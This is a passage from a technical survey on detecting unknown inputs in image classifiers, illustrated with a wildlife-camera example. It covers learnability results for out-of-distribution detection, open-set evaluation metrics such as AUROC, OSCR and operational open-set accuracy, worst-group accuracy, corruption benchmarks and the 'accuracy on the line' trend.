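A score might also fail because it uses the features badly. To separate this problem from information missing from the features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both known and unknown pictures to tell them apart. No real detector has this advantage. They tested four ImageNet networks, and even the oracle made errors on the harder collections of unknown pictures.

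They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any method based on those features. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can use only a weighted sum of the features, and a more flexible one might find differences that it misses. A detector can also use earlier layers of the network. Still, if dogs and cats had identical features, no score based on those features could separate them.

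The oracle did much better than ordinary detectors, so there was some useful information that the detectors' scores did not use. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated known from unknown pictures, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one collection of unknowns made detection worse on others, so a developer who has seen only known classes can't tell which to keep.

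### Networks pretrained on broad data

The dog test involved a network that had seen only three classes. A network pretrained on millions of varied pictures has probably learned to distinguish dogs from cats, even if the developer later gives it only three labels. This weakens the argument about missing features for such networks, but the problem of choosing among features remains.

Li and colleagues' own results support this. They tested networks on ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. With the maximum logit as the score, FPR95 was 80% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and 45% for the largest DINOv2 network, which was pretrained on a huge collection of internet images. The DINOv2 network's oracle still had an AUROC below 0.95, and the best ordinary score still did much worse than the oracle.

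Part of the improvement may come from pretraining on the "unknown" classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC rose sharply among those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger dataset that the ImageNet-OOD pictures come from. They acknowledge that pretraining on similar examples "softens" the problem.

This weakens the test as a measure of how networks handle something entirely new, but it helps the reserve. Porcupines that appeared in the pretraining pictures are still an unknown class for the ten-species classifier, and features that describe their quills can help the classifier reject them. The reserve doesn't get this help with animals, equipment or viewing conditions that are also missing from the pretraining data.

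*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) partly answers Li and colleagues' argument, though Balachandran presents the work as complementary to it. Balachandran retrained a pretrained document classifier several times, each time leaving out one type, such as memos or forms, and treating it as unknown. An oracle that measured how the network's features changed when some components were switched off had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99. The Mahalanobis distance, which used only known documents, scored 0.86 to 0.94.

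These results agree with Li and colleagues that ordinary detectors miss available information, but a score of 0.94 is still useful. Results on internet messages were more mixed. When the unknown messages were about Mac hardware, every ordinary detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the oracle reached 0.88. The argument that these methods answer the wrong question therefore explains why they can fail badly, but it doesn't predict how often they will, which depends on the features and on which unknown inputs arrive.

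### What it means for detection to be learnable

A perfect description of the known data would not be enough to choose the best detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the exact probability density of the known inputs as the score gives an AUROC of 0.86, while treating lower numbers as more likely to be known gives 0.92. But if the unknown inputs were centred on −2, the first score would still have an AUROC of 0.86, and the second would fall to 0.08. The known data are the same in both cases, so no one could tell from them which score is better.

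Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study this limit mathematically, extending a conference paper they published in 2022. They ask whether an algorithm that sees only known examples can get as close as desired to the best possible detector by using more of them. Formally, OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm A satisfies

E_S[R_D(A(S))] − inf_h R_D(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n → ∞

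S is a training set of n known examples, and A(S) is the rule that the algorithm learns from it. D consists of a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of unknown inputs, and the share of each in use. R_D is the average error under D, and inf_h R_D(h) is the lowest error that rules in the chosen family can approach. The same ε(n) has to work for every D in a stated collection. Even when a problem is learnable, the learned rule may make many errors, because the best rule in the family may also make many.

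Fang and colleagues prove that detection isn't learnable if the collection includes every possible D. The only exception is a trivial family whose rules all accept and reject the same inputs. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could be either known or unknown. For example, 10% of known animals and 10% of unknown ones might appear in fog so thick that their pictures look the same, while a detector can separate all the others.

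If 1% of the animals are unknown, accepting the foggy pictures causes errors on 0.1% of all pictures, and rejecting them causes errors on 9.9%. If 90% are unknown, accepting them causes errors on 9%, and rejecting them causes errors on 1%. The training photos contain no information about the share of unknown animals, so no algorithm can make the better choice in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove that for common neural-network detectors with one known class, a single case of overlap makes detection unlearnable when the share of unknowns can take any value.

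Ordinary classification is learnable when the family of rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility. Fang and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension isn't enough for OOD detection, even when known and unknown inputs never overlap. They suggest that it might be enough if the family always contained a perfect rule.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproved that conjecture. In its counterexample, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule rejects one number and accepts all the others. This family of rules is very simple, with a VC dimension of 1, and one of its rules is perfect. But a learner can never tell from the known examples which of the missing numbers is the unknown one.

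They also prove that when the only condition is that known and unknown inputs don't overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of unknown inputs. If a fifth of the inputs are unknown, this limit is 16%, not much better than the 20% error from accepting every input as known.

### Conditions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of guarantee. With uniform learnability, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy. With non-uniform learnability, the algorithm will eventually reach that accuracy, but the number of examples depends on the distributions and has no fixed limit. In all cases below, known and unknown inputs do not overlap.

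| Further condition | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance τ between known and unknown inputs | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| A smooth probability density for the known or the unknown inputs | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| A convex region of known inputs, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
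| A convex region, and known inputs with a probability density | Yes | No, even if the region has a limited size |

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The proof for a minimum distance uses a detector that accepts every input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. This detector never accepts an unknown input, and it rejects fewer known ones as the training set grows. The nearest-neighbour score with a fixed threshold works similarly.

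A real system can easily meet the condition of limited size, because pixel values have a fixed range and a developer can scale all feature vectors to the same length. But the number of examples needed can still be enormous. Covering a region ten times as wide as τ takes on the order of 100 examples in two dimensions and 10^20 in twenty. Real photos occupy only a small part of the possible space, so covering them may take far fewer examples, but the theorem gives no estimate.

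Fang and colleagues give another condition that digital photos technically meet. They show that some neural network makes detection learnable without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture with 256 levels per colour has about 10^7,398 possible versions, which is finite but far too many for the guarantee to be useful.

Convexity is unlikely for ten species. Their features will usually form separate clusters, and a line from the lion cluster to the elephant cluster may pass through the features of an unknown animal. Smoothness is more plausible because photos change gradually with light and pose. However, the algorithm requires a limit, set in advance, on how abruptly the density can change, and a developer can't measure this for unknown animals.

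A developer can make the overlap less harmful by estimating the share of unknown animals. Garov and Chaudhuri note that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the algorithm is given this share. Rangers could estimate it by labelling a random sample of recent photos. In the fog example, they would then know whether to accept or reject the doubtful pictures. Some errors would remain, and the share could change with the seasons.

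The minimum distance is the most useful condition. Far unknowns such as trucks may well meet it, but whether near unknowns do can depend on the network. Photos of dogs and cats are easy to tell apart, but their features overlapped in Li and colleagues' three-class network. Broad pretraining can create a gap between such features. The developer still has to choose τ without seeing the unknown animals. Stand-ins can help with that choice, but a value of τ that rejects every truck may still accept an unfamiliar antelope.

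## Measuring the rejection of unknown inputs

A classifier that can reject inputs can make three kinds of error: accepting an unknown input, rejecting a known one, or accepting a known one but giving it the wrong label. A stricter acceptance threshold lets through fewer unknown and mislabelled inputs, but it also rejects more inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The common measures count these errors differently, so they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

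Suppose the reserve tests its classifier on 1,000 photos of the ten known species and 1,000 photos of other animals. At the chosen threshold, the results are as follows.

| Photos | Accepted, right label | Accepted, wrong label | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 known | 855 | 45 | 100 |
| 1,000 unknown | none possible | 300 | 700 |

### Results at one threshold

The correct classification rate (CCR) is the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly, which here is 855 out of 1,000, or 85.5%. The unknown rejection rate (URR) is the share of unknown inputs that the system rejects, which here is 70%. The other 30% is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts.

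Cruz and colleagues combine the two rates into open-set accuracy (OSA):

OSA = α × CCR + (1 − α) × URR

The weight α is usually the share of known inputs in the test, here 0.5, so open-set accuracy is 77.75%, meaning the system handled 1,555 of the 2,000 photos correctly. This figure includes all three errors but doesn't show which are common. A system with a CCR of 70% and a URR of 85.5% would get the same score. Open-set accuracy also counts a rejected lion and a mislabelled lion as equally bad, although a ranger can find the rejected one by looking through the rejected photos.

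Open-set F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the known classes. The system accepted 1,200 photos and labelled 855 of them correctly, so its precision is 71.25%. Its recall equals the CCR, 85.5%, which gives an F1 of 77.7%. This is micro F1, which pools all the photos, unlike the macro F1 used in WILDS.

F1 counts an accepted porcupine as a false alarm for the species whose label it gets, but a correct rejection adds nothing to the score. *OpenAUC* (2022) shows that F1 can therefore stay the same when a system rejects fewer unknown inputs. Suppose a second system rejects the 45 photos of known species that the first mislabelled, and accepts 45 more photos of unknown ones. It still accepts 1,200 photos and labels 855 correctly, so F1 doesn't change, but the unknown rejection rate falls from 70% to 65.5%.

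A system can get a moderate F1 score without rejecting any inputs. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* reports a test on simulated data in which a closed-set classifier gave every unknown input a known label. It was right on only 35% of all inputs, but its macro F1 was 59% and its micro F1 was 52%.

### Ranking known inputs above unknown ones

Other measures use the rejection scores over a range of thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. It is also the area under a curve that plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold moves. If three known photos score 9, 7 and 4 and two unknown photos score 6 and 2, the known photo scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

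AUROC doesn't measure whether known inputs get the right class label, so a classifier that labelled every lion a hyena could still score a perfect 1. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) found a milder case in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*. They trained ImageNet classifiers with outlier exposure and a related method, using stand-in unknowns that closely resembled the known classes. The classifiers still separated known from unknown inputs well, as measured by AUROC, but became less accurate on the known classes.

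AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If every known photo scored 0.52 and every unknown one 0.50, AUROC would be a perfect 1, but raising the threshold from 0.51 to 0.53 would reject every photo. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) proposes a measure that penalises such narrow gaps. The measure is the average of the areas under the two error-rate curves, plotted against the threshold, so lower is better. The result is 0.49 in this example but would be 0.10 if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1. In one comparison, a model with an AUROC above 95% got the worst result on this measure.

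The drawback is that rescaling the scores changes the result. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, objected to an older measure for this reason. Squaring a classifier's softmax scores improved its result on that measure without changing the order of the scores or, therefore, the choices open to a developer.

FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. The reserve's threshold accepts 90% of known photos. Accepting 95% would require a more lenient threshold, so FPR95 would be at least 30%. A developer can set the 95% threshold using known photos alone. Like AUROC, FPR95 does not account for wrong labels, and it describes performance at only one threshold.

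The definition varies between papers. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the definition above, but *What Information Matters?* (2026) reverses it, giving the share of known inputs rejected when the threshold rejects 95% of unknown ones. The two versions describe different points on the curve, so readers can't compare their values directly.

Bhatti and colleagues also use the reversed version, and their results for CLIP show that scores with similar AUROCs can differ considerably on it. The AUROCs of the nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and energy scores were within half a point of each other. But when thresholds were set to reject 95% of unknown pictures, the Mahalanobis score also rejected 52% of known ones, compared with 38% for each of the other two.

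The Mahalanobis score did best on a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of rejected inputs that are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown inputs that the system rejects. At the reserve's threshold, precision is 700/800, or 87.5%, and recall is 70%. AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. It reflects both the rejection of known inputs and the acceptance of unknown ones but, again, not wrong labels.

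Because AUPR is an average, it can favour a system that is worse at the threshold a developer needs. Dhamija and colleagues plotted precision-recall curves for several algorithms from a contest on predicting clicks on adverts. The algorithm with the largest area under its curve was almost never the best at a given level of recall. Two others had equal areas, but one of them could never reach a precision above 0.5.

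All these measures also require a score for every unknown input. Some systems run an object detector to find the animals in a photo and then classify what it finds. If the detector misses a porcupine, the porcupine never gets a rejection score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows that AUROC and FPR95 do not count such misses.

### Including the labels

Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, adapted from a curve used in face recognition, to measure labelling and rejection together. It plots CCR against FPR as the threshold changes. At the reserve's threshold, FPR is 30% and CCR is 85.5%. At the most lenient threshold, the system accepts everything, so CCR equals ordinary closed-set accuracy. Suppose 45 of the 100 rejected photos would have got the right label. The closed-set accuracy of the reserve's classifier would then be 90%.

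The curve can reveal differences that appear only at strict thresholds. Dhamija and colleagues trained two small networks on handwritten digits and tested them on 10,032 characters from the Devanagari script. One had ordinary training, and the other also learned to give every digit equal probability when shown a handwritten letter, much as in outlier exposure. The table shows CCR at four levels of FPR.

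| Share of unknown characters accepted | Ordinary training | Trained with letters as stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 1% | 8% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 87% |
| 0.01% | 0% | 71% |

The last row depends on a single Devanagari character, since 0.01% of 10,032 is about one. Measuring such low rates reliably takes a much larger set of unknown inputs.

A developer who wants a single number can report one point on the curve. *GHOST* (2025) uses the FPR at which CCR is 95% of closed-set accuracy. For the reserve, closed-set accuracy is 90%, so the CCR is 85.5% and the FPR at that point is 30%. This measure is like FPR95, except that a known photo counts only if it is both accepted and labelled correctly.

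The alternative is the area under the whole curve, which some papers call AUOSCR. *OpenAUC* interprets it as the probability that a random known input gets the right label and also scores higher than a random unknown one. In the five-photo example, if the classifier mislabels one known photo, OpenAUC is 4/6, or 0.67, when that photo is the one that scored 4, and 3/6, or 0.5, when it is the one that scored 7. Accuracy and AUROC are the same in both cases, but a threshold of 5 would reject the mislabelled photo only when it scored 4.

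OpenAUC also limits how many unknown photos a system can accept at a given threshold. If OpenAUC is k, at most a share 1 − k of all pairs of known and unknown photos can be in the wrong order. Every pair of a rejected known photo and an accepted unknown one is in the wrong order, so a threshold that rejects a share a of known photos must reject at least 1 − (1 − k)/a of unknown ones. With an OpenAUC of 0.9, a threshold that rejects 20% of known photos must reject at least half of the unknown ones. At 5%, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

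According to *GHOST*, this area has many of the same problems as AUROC because it averages over thresholds that no one would use. It can also hide failures on individual classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues tested outlier exposure and the related method on handwritten digits, with some stand-in letters that looked like a 1. CCR for the digit 1 was as low as 58% with some rejection scores, while for most other digits it was always above 96%.

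The main measures differ in three ways that affect which one a developer should use.

| Measure | Counts wrong labels on known inputs? | Describes one threshold? | Changes with the share of unknowns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | No | No | No |
| FPR95 | No | Yes | No |
| AUPR | No | No | Yes |
| CCR at a fixed FPR | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAUC | Yes | No | No |
| Open-set F1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-set accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless α is fixed |

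### When unknown animals are rare

Half of the reserve's test photos showed unknown species, but in use the share might be 1%, or 100 photos in 10,000. If the system still rejected 10% of known photos and 70% of unknown ones, it would reject 990 known photos and 70 unknown ones. Only 70 of the 1,060 rejections, or 6.6%, would be correct, compared with 87.5% in the test. AUROC would stay the same, because it compares one random known photo with one random unknown photo, however many there are of each.

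For this reason, *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when unknown inputs are rare, and recommends AUPR for such cases. But an AUPR measured on a balanced test would be misleading too. A developer can instead measure the two rates once and calculate precision for any share π of unknown inputs:

precision = π × URR / (π × URR + (1 − π) × share of known inputs rejected)

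If unknown animals made up 5% of the photos, precision would be 27%.

A precision of 6.6% may still be useful. A ranger looking for new species would have to check 1,060 photos instead of 10,000 and would find 70 of the 100 unknown animals. Unknown animals this rare hardly affect counts of known species, because the system would accept only 30 of them, compared with about 446 photos of known species that it would mislabel.

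A system that never rejects anything can then score higher on open-set accuracy. With 1% unknown photos, the reserve's threshold gives 0.99 × 85.5% + 0.01 × 70%, or 85.3%. Accepting everything gives 0.99 × 90%, or 89.1%. Rejection improves open-set accuracy only if unknown animals make up more than about 6% of the photos.

*OpenAUC* raises this as an objection to normalised accuracy, a very similar measure. On two of its benchmarks, the threshold with the best normalised accuracy rejected very few unknown pictures. This is a flaw only if the weights are wrong. If all errors are equally bad and unknown animals are rare, accepting everything is the better policy. If the reserve considers a missed new species as bad as ten ordinary errors, the weight of unknown photos rises from 1% to about 9%, and rejection becomes worthwhile.

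### Operational open-set accuracy

Someone has to choose a rejection threshold before the system receives any real unknown inputs. Many papers avoid choosing one in advance by reporting AUROC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, or by using the test set itself to find the best threshold. Cruz and colleagues proposed operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), which makes the choice of threshold part of the test.

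1. Collect validation photos of the known classes and a set of stand-in unknowns.
2. Calculate open-set accuracy at every possible threshold, and keep the threshold that gives the highest value.
3. Apply that threshold to new photos of the known classes and to unknown photos from a different collection. The open-set accuracy on these photos is the OOSA.

In the main experiment, the stand-ins were about 9,800 photos of classes similar to the known ImageNet classes. The test used seven other collections of unknown photos. Another experiment used easier stand-ins, from classes less like the known ones. The table shows one comparison from each experiment in which AUROC and OOSA favoured different scores. Both comparisons used the Hiera-H network.

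| Test unknowns | Stand-ins | Score | AUROC | OOSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places (photos of scenes) | Hard | NNGuide | 0.85 | 0.745 |
| Places (photos of scenes) | Hard | Softmax | 0.83 | 0.754 |
| Classes similar to known ones | Easy | PostMax | 0.77 | 0.634 |
| Classes similar to known ones | Easy | Softmax | 0.73 | 0.673 |

NNGuide adjusts the network's confidence using the features of stored training photos. On Places, it did better than softmax on AUROC and FPR95 but worse on open-set accuracy (OOSA). One likely reason is that softmax confidence tends to be low on known photos that the classifier mislabels. These low scores reduce softmax's AUROC because the photos are known, but they don't reduce its open-set accuracy, since a mislabelled photo counts as an error whether or not the system rejects it.

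Later results support this explanation. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal on OpenImage-O, another collection of unknown photos. NNGuide had the higher AUROC (0.881 against 0.875) but the lower OOSA (0.770 against 0.785). It also had a slightly smaller area under the OSCR curve (0.781 against 0.788), which includes the labels but doesn't require choosing a threshold. At least part of the difference therefore seems to come from counting the labels.

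The choice of stand-ins may contribute too. When Cruz and colleagues used the easier stand-ins, NNGuide beat softmax on Places by OOSA as well, 0.766 to 0.748. But they also changed the known test photos, so the stand-ins may not be the only cause.

The threshold more likely explains why PostMax did worse than softmax. PostMax, which divides the top logit by the length of the feature vector, still ranked known photos above unknown ones more often than softmax did. But the threshold that worked best with easy stand-ins for unknown photos probably accepted too many of the harder unknown photos as known.

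The validation set had equal numbers of known and unknown photos, while the test set had 10,000 known and about 49,000 unknown. If Cruz and colleagues weighted the two groups by size, as they did in most of their experiments, a system that rejected every photo would have scored 83%, well above PostMax and softmax.

Another weakness of both comparisons is that some of the "unknown" photos a system accepted may have shown known classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an analysis that found that Places (59.5%) and the set of similar classes (over 40%) overlapped heavily with known ImageNet classes.

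The choice of stand-ins can change which score performs better. Using the older ResNet-50 network, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the same scores on the same known photos and on unknown photos of plants, but chose the threshold with two sets of stand-ins. With stand-ins from OpenImage-O, PostMax had an OOSA of 0.762 and softmax 0.745. With the hard, overlapping set, PostMax fell to 0.571 and softmax only to 0.702.

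PostMax probably scored low because its threshold was far too strict. Its results on the plants and two other collections are all consistent with rejecting almost every unknown photo but accepting and correctly labelling only about 14% of the known ones. The average of 100% and 14% is 57%, barely better than the 50% from rejecting everything.

### The case for threshold-free measures

*OpenAUC* argues that a good measure should not depend on a threshold. The best threshold varies with the share of unknown inputs, which the developer doesn't know during training. For example, the reserve classifier's threshold helps when half of the photos are unknown but does harm when only 1% are. A measure based on one threshold could make a good scoring method look bad because the developer guessed wrong about its future use. The user can change the threshold later, but that won't improve the order of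 the scores.

Cruz and colleagues accept the paper's other requirements, which are that a measure should check the labels of known inputs, check that unknown inputs get low scores, and produce a single number. They reject the requirement about thresholds because an engineer has to set a threshold anyway, and usually has a rough idea of how many unknown inputs to expect. They think a measure should help find a threshold that will work on new data.

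The ResNet-50 results support both sides. The 19-point gap between two sets of stand-ins makes OOSA a poor basis for general claims about which score is best. But with a threshold chosen using the hard stand-ins, a reserve's system would have rejected most images of lions and elephants, and PostMax's AUROC of 0.88 on the same plants would not have shown this. Threshold-free measures are therefore better for comparing methods in research, while OOSA is better for checking a complete system for a particular site, preferably with several sets of stand-ins.

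*OpenAUC* acknowledges that an average over all thresholds could favour the wrong system when only strict thresholds matter, as with a self-driving car that has to detect nearly all unknown objects. For such cases, the paper suggests using only the relevant part of the area under the curve. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) also considers detection speed for systems that act over time. In its harder tests, some detectors ranked normal and abnormal situations well but were slow to cross their alarm thresholds.

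Researchers in late 2026 still use different sets of metrics. Van den Bergh and colleagues report accuracy, AUROC, AUOSCR and OOSA, and rely mainly on the last two. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents its main gains in AUROC, OSCR and closed-set accuracy.

### A face watchlist and a photo-sorting tool

A face watchlist system compares people passing a camera with a short list of wanted people. Almost everyone who passes is unknown to the system, and a guard has to check every match. If 100,000 people pass in a day, an FPR of 1% produces about 1,000 false alarms, and an FPR of 0.01% produces about 10. The most suitable measure is therefore CCR at a very low FPR, which shows what share of wanted people the system correctly identifies while producing few enough false alarms for the guard to check.

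Researchers often plot the OSCR curve with a logarithmic false positive rate (FPR) axis to make low rates easier to see. Some systems have no usable threshold at those rates. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that some methods give many inputs the maximum score of 1. If 2% of unknown inputs get that score, no threshold can reduce FPR below 2% without rejecting every input.

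By contrast, when a tool sorts family photos into albums by person, putting a stranger in someone's album and leaving a relative unsorted are both small nuisances. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) similarly recommends focusing on low FPR when people must check the matches and on high CCR in automated, low-security systems. OOSA suits the sorting tool if the developer can estimate how many photos show strangers and sets α to match.

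## Measuring accuracy and confidence when known classes look different

The reserve needs a classifier that rejects porcupines but still recognises known species when its cameras photograph them at night, in fog or at new sites. A system that rejected every night photo would never accept an unknown animal after dark, but it would also miss every lion in those photos.

The simplest measure of this second ability is the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on ordinary test photos minus accuracy on photos that look different. A classifier that is right on 90% of day photos and 40% of night photos has a gap of 50 percentage points. A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a program that guessed at random among the ten species would have a gap of about zero.

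### Worst-group accuracy

Suppose the reserve tests that classifier on 900 day photos and 100 night photos. It labels 810 of the day photos and 40 of the night photos correctly, so its average accuracy is 85%. Its worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 40%. If retraining raised day accuracy to 95% and cut night accuracy to 20%, average accuracy would rise to 87.5% even though worst-group accuracy had halved.

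*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports that two fake-news detectors averaged 91.58% and 91.63% accuracy on posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest topics. Another detector averaged 88.65%, with 97% on military posts and 75% on science posts.

According to Yu and colleagues, benchmarks built around under-represented groups usually report accuracy on the worst group, while benchmarks that test on new sites or image styles usually report average accuracy. The worst group is often the smallest, so its score is less certain. If a classifier scores 40% on 100 night photos, its true accuracy could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Picking the lowest of many scores also exaggerates how badly the classifier does on its worst group. If 20 sites each supply 25 test photos and the classifier is 90% accurate at all of them, the worst site will score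 about 78% on average by chance alone.

Developers can also train a model to do better on its worst group. Group DRO, for example, minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. It needs a group label for each training photo. Delzer and Bender also found that developers could not reliably choose between models or tune their settings when they had very few validation examples from small groups.

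### Corruption error

Collecting labelled photos of every condition takes a long time. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) offered a quicker test that uses software to alter existing photos. Their dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photos, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

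The corruption error for one kind of corruption, c, compares a classifier with the early network AlexNet:

CE_c = Σ_s E_(s,c) / Σ_s E^AlexNet_(s,c)

E_(s,c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the result. Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over all 15 kinds of corruption. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean photos, leaving only the errors that the corruption adds.

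The two versions can rank networks differently. Suppose AlexNet's error rate were 40% on clean photos and averaged 70% in fog, while a newer network's were 20% and 55%. The newer network's corruption error would be 55/70, or 79%, because it makes fewer mistakes in fog. Its relative corruption error would be 35/30, or 117%, because its error rate rises by 35 percentage points in fog, while AlexNet's rises by 30.

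Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar in the networks of the time. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% and a clean error rate of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's clean error rate of 43.5%. But by the relative measure, ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet. Nearly all the progress had come from better accuracy on clean photos.

Mean corruption error gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, regardless of how often each occurs in use, and infrared is not among them. The corruptions are also artificial, and robustness to them may not carry over to natural changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. It found that robustness to artificial changes was at best weakly related to robustness on unaltered photos from new sources.

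### Accuracy on the line

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new test photos for ImageNet by following the original procedure as closely as they could. On this new set, ImageNetV2, classifiers lost about 11 to 14 points of accuracy. Their order hardly changed, though, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

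The loss is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error with 10,000 photos is only about one percentage point. The newest classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, but they should have lost the most if developers had tuned their classifiers to the original test set over the years. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder to classify. When they kept only the easiest candidates for the new set, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

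In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested more than 3,000 trained models and found similar lines for many other shifts. They stretched the accuracy scale near 0% and 100% to make the lines straighter, so that going from 84% to 98% counts about as much as going from 50% to 84%. On this scale, a line explained 99.6% of the variation in results on ImageNetV2. For wildlife cameras at new sites, a line explained 88% of the variation among pretrained classifiers and 54% among those trained from scratch.

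### Effective robustness

If accuracy under a shift mostly follows laboratory accuracy, a classifier may do better in fog simply because it is better at everything. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed effective robustness, which is accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy that the trend predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_lab(f))

β is the trend fitted to ordinary classifiers. If a model scores 70% under a shift where the trend predicts 64%, its effective robustness is 6 points. For a real example, ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet test and 67.0% on ImageNetV2. The line of Recht and colleagues predicts 66.7%, so its effective robustness is only 0.3 points.

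A change in training can lower a model's accuracy under a shift and still leave it with a positive value. If the model with 70% had scored 72% under the same shift before the change, the change reduced its accuracy, even though the model is now above the trend. Taori and colleagues call this difference of −2 points relative robustness, and recommend that developers look for gains on both measures.

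In a test on video frames that people can barely tell apart, networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to pixels averaged 6.7 points above the trend. But among ResNet-50 networks, this training lowered accuracy on the frames by an average of 8.5 points.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the trend, while another trained on 300 million Google images was 0.23 points below it.

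### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions from the start. Tumour classifiers with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) examined five more datasets and found that on four of them, to varying degrees, higher accuracy on familiar data could go with lower accuracy on shifted data.

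Shortcuts can cause such a reversal, because a classifier that relies more on the waterhole does better in the laboratory and worse elsewhere. Wrong labels can add to the problem. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which colour was a shortcut. Classifiers with higher laboratory accuracy also did better under the shift when the training set had few wrong labels, but did worse when it had many.

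A line can also mislead when it does appear. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained models to predict whether American workers earned more than $50,000, and many of the models gave everyone the same answer. Such a model's accuracy depends only on how common that answer is in each test set, so these models all land on the same point of the graph. A line from that point to the working models can fit well without showing how the working models compare with each other.

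The strongest challenge to the line is that averaging can hide groups of photos on which it fails. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 2,980 classifiers on photos from three of the cameras used by Beery and colleagues and tested them on 6,122 photos from another camera. Across classifiers, the correlation between laboratory accuracy and accuracy at the new camera was 0.89. They then searched for the photos that would make this correlation as low as possible. On one set of about 1,000 photos, it was −0.77, meaning that classifiers that did better in the laboratory tended to do worse on those photos.

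Both correlations can hold at once. Suppose, for example, that 840 photos from a new camera resemble the training photos and 160 do not.

| Classifier | Laboratory accuracy | 840 similar photos | 160 different photos | All 1,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 30% | 72% |
| B | 80% | 65% | 50% | 63% |

Classifier A is better overall, but a reserve whose photos were mostly of the different kind should choose B.

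A search through thousands of photos might find such a set by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked the result on classifiers they had not used in the search. The correlation was close to zero on the photos that classifiers most often got wrong, so the search had not simply picked the hardest photos. The selected photos included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the others tended to show bobcats in daylight, in the centre of the frame.

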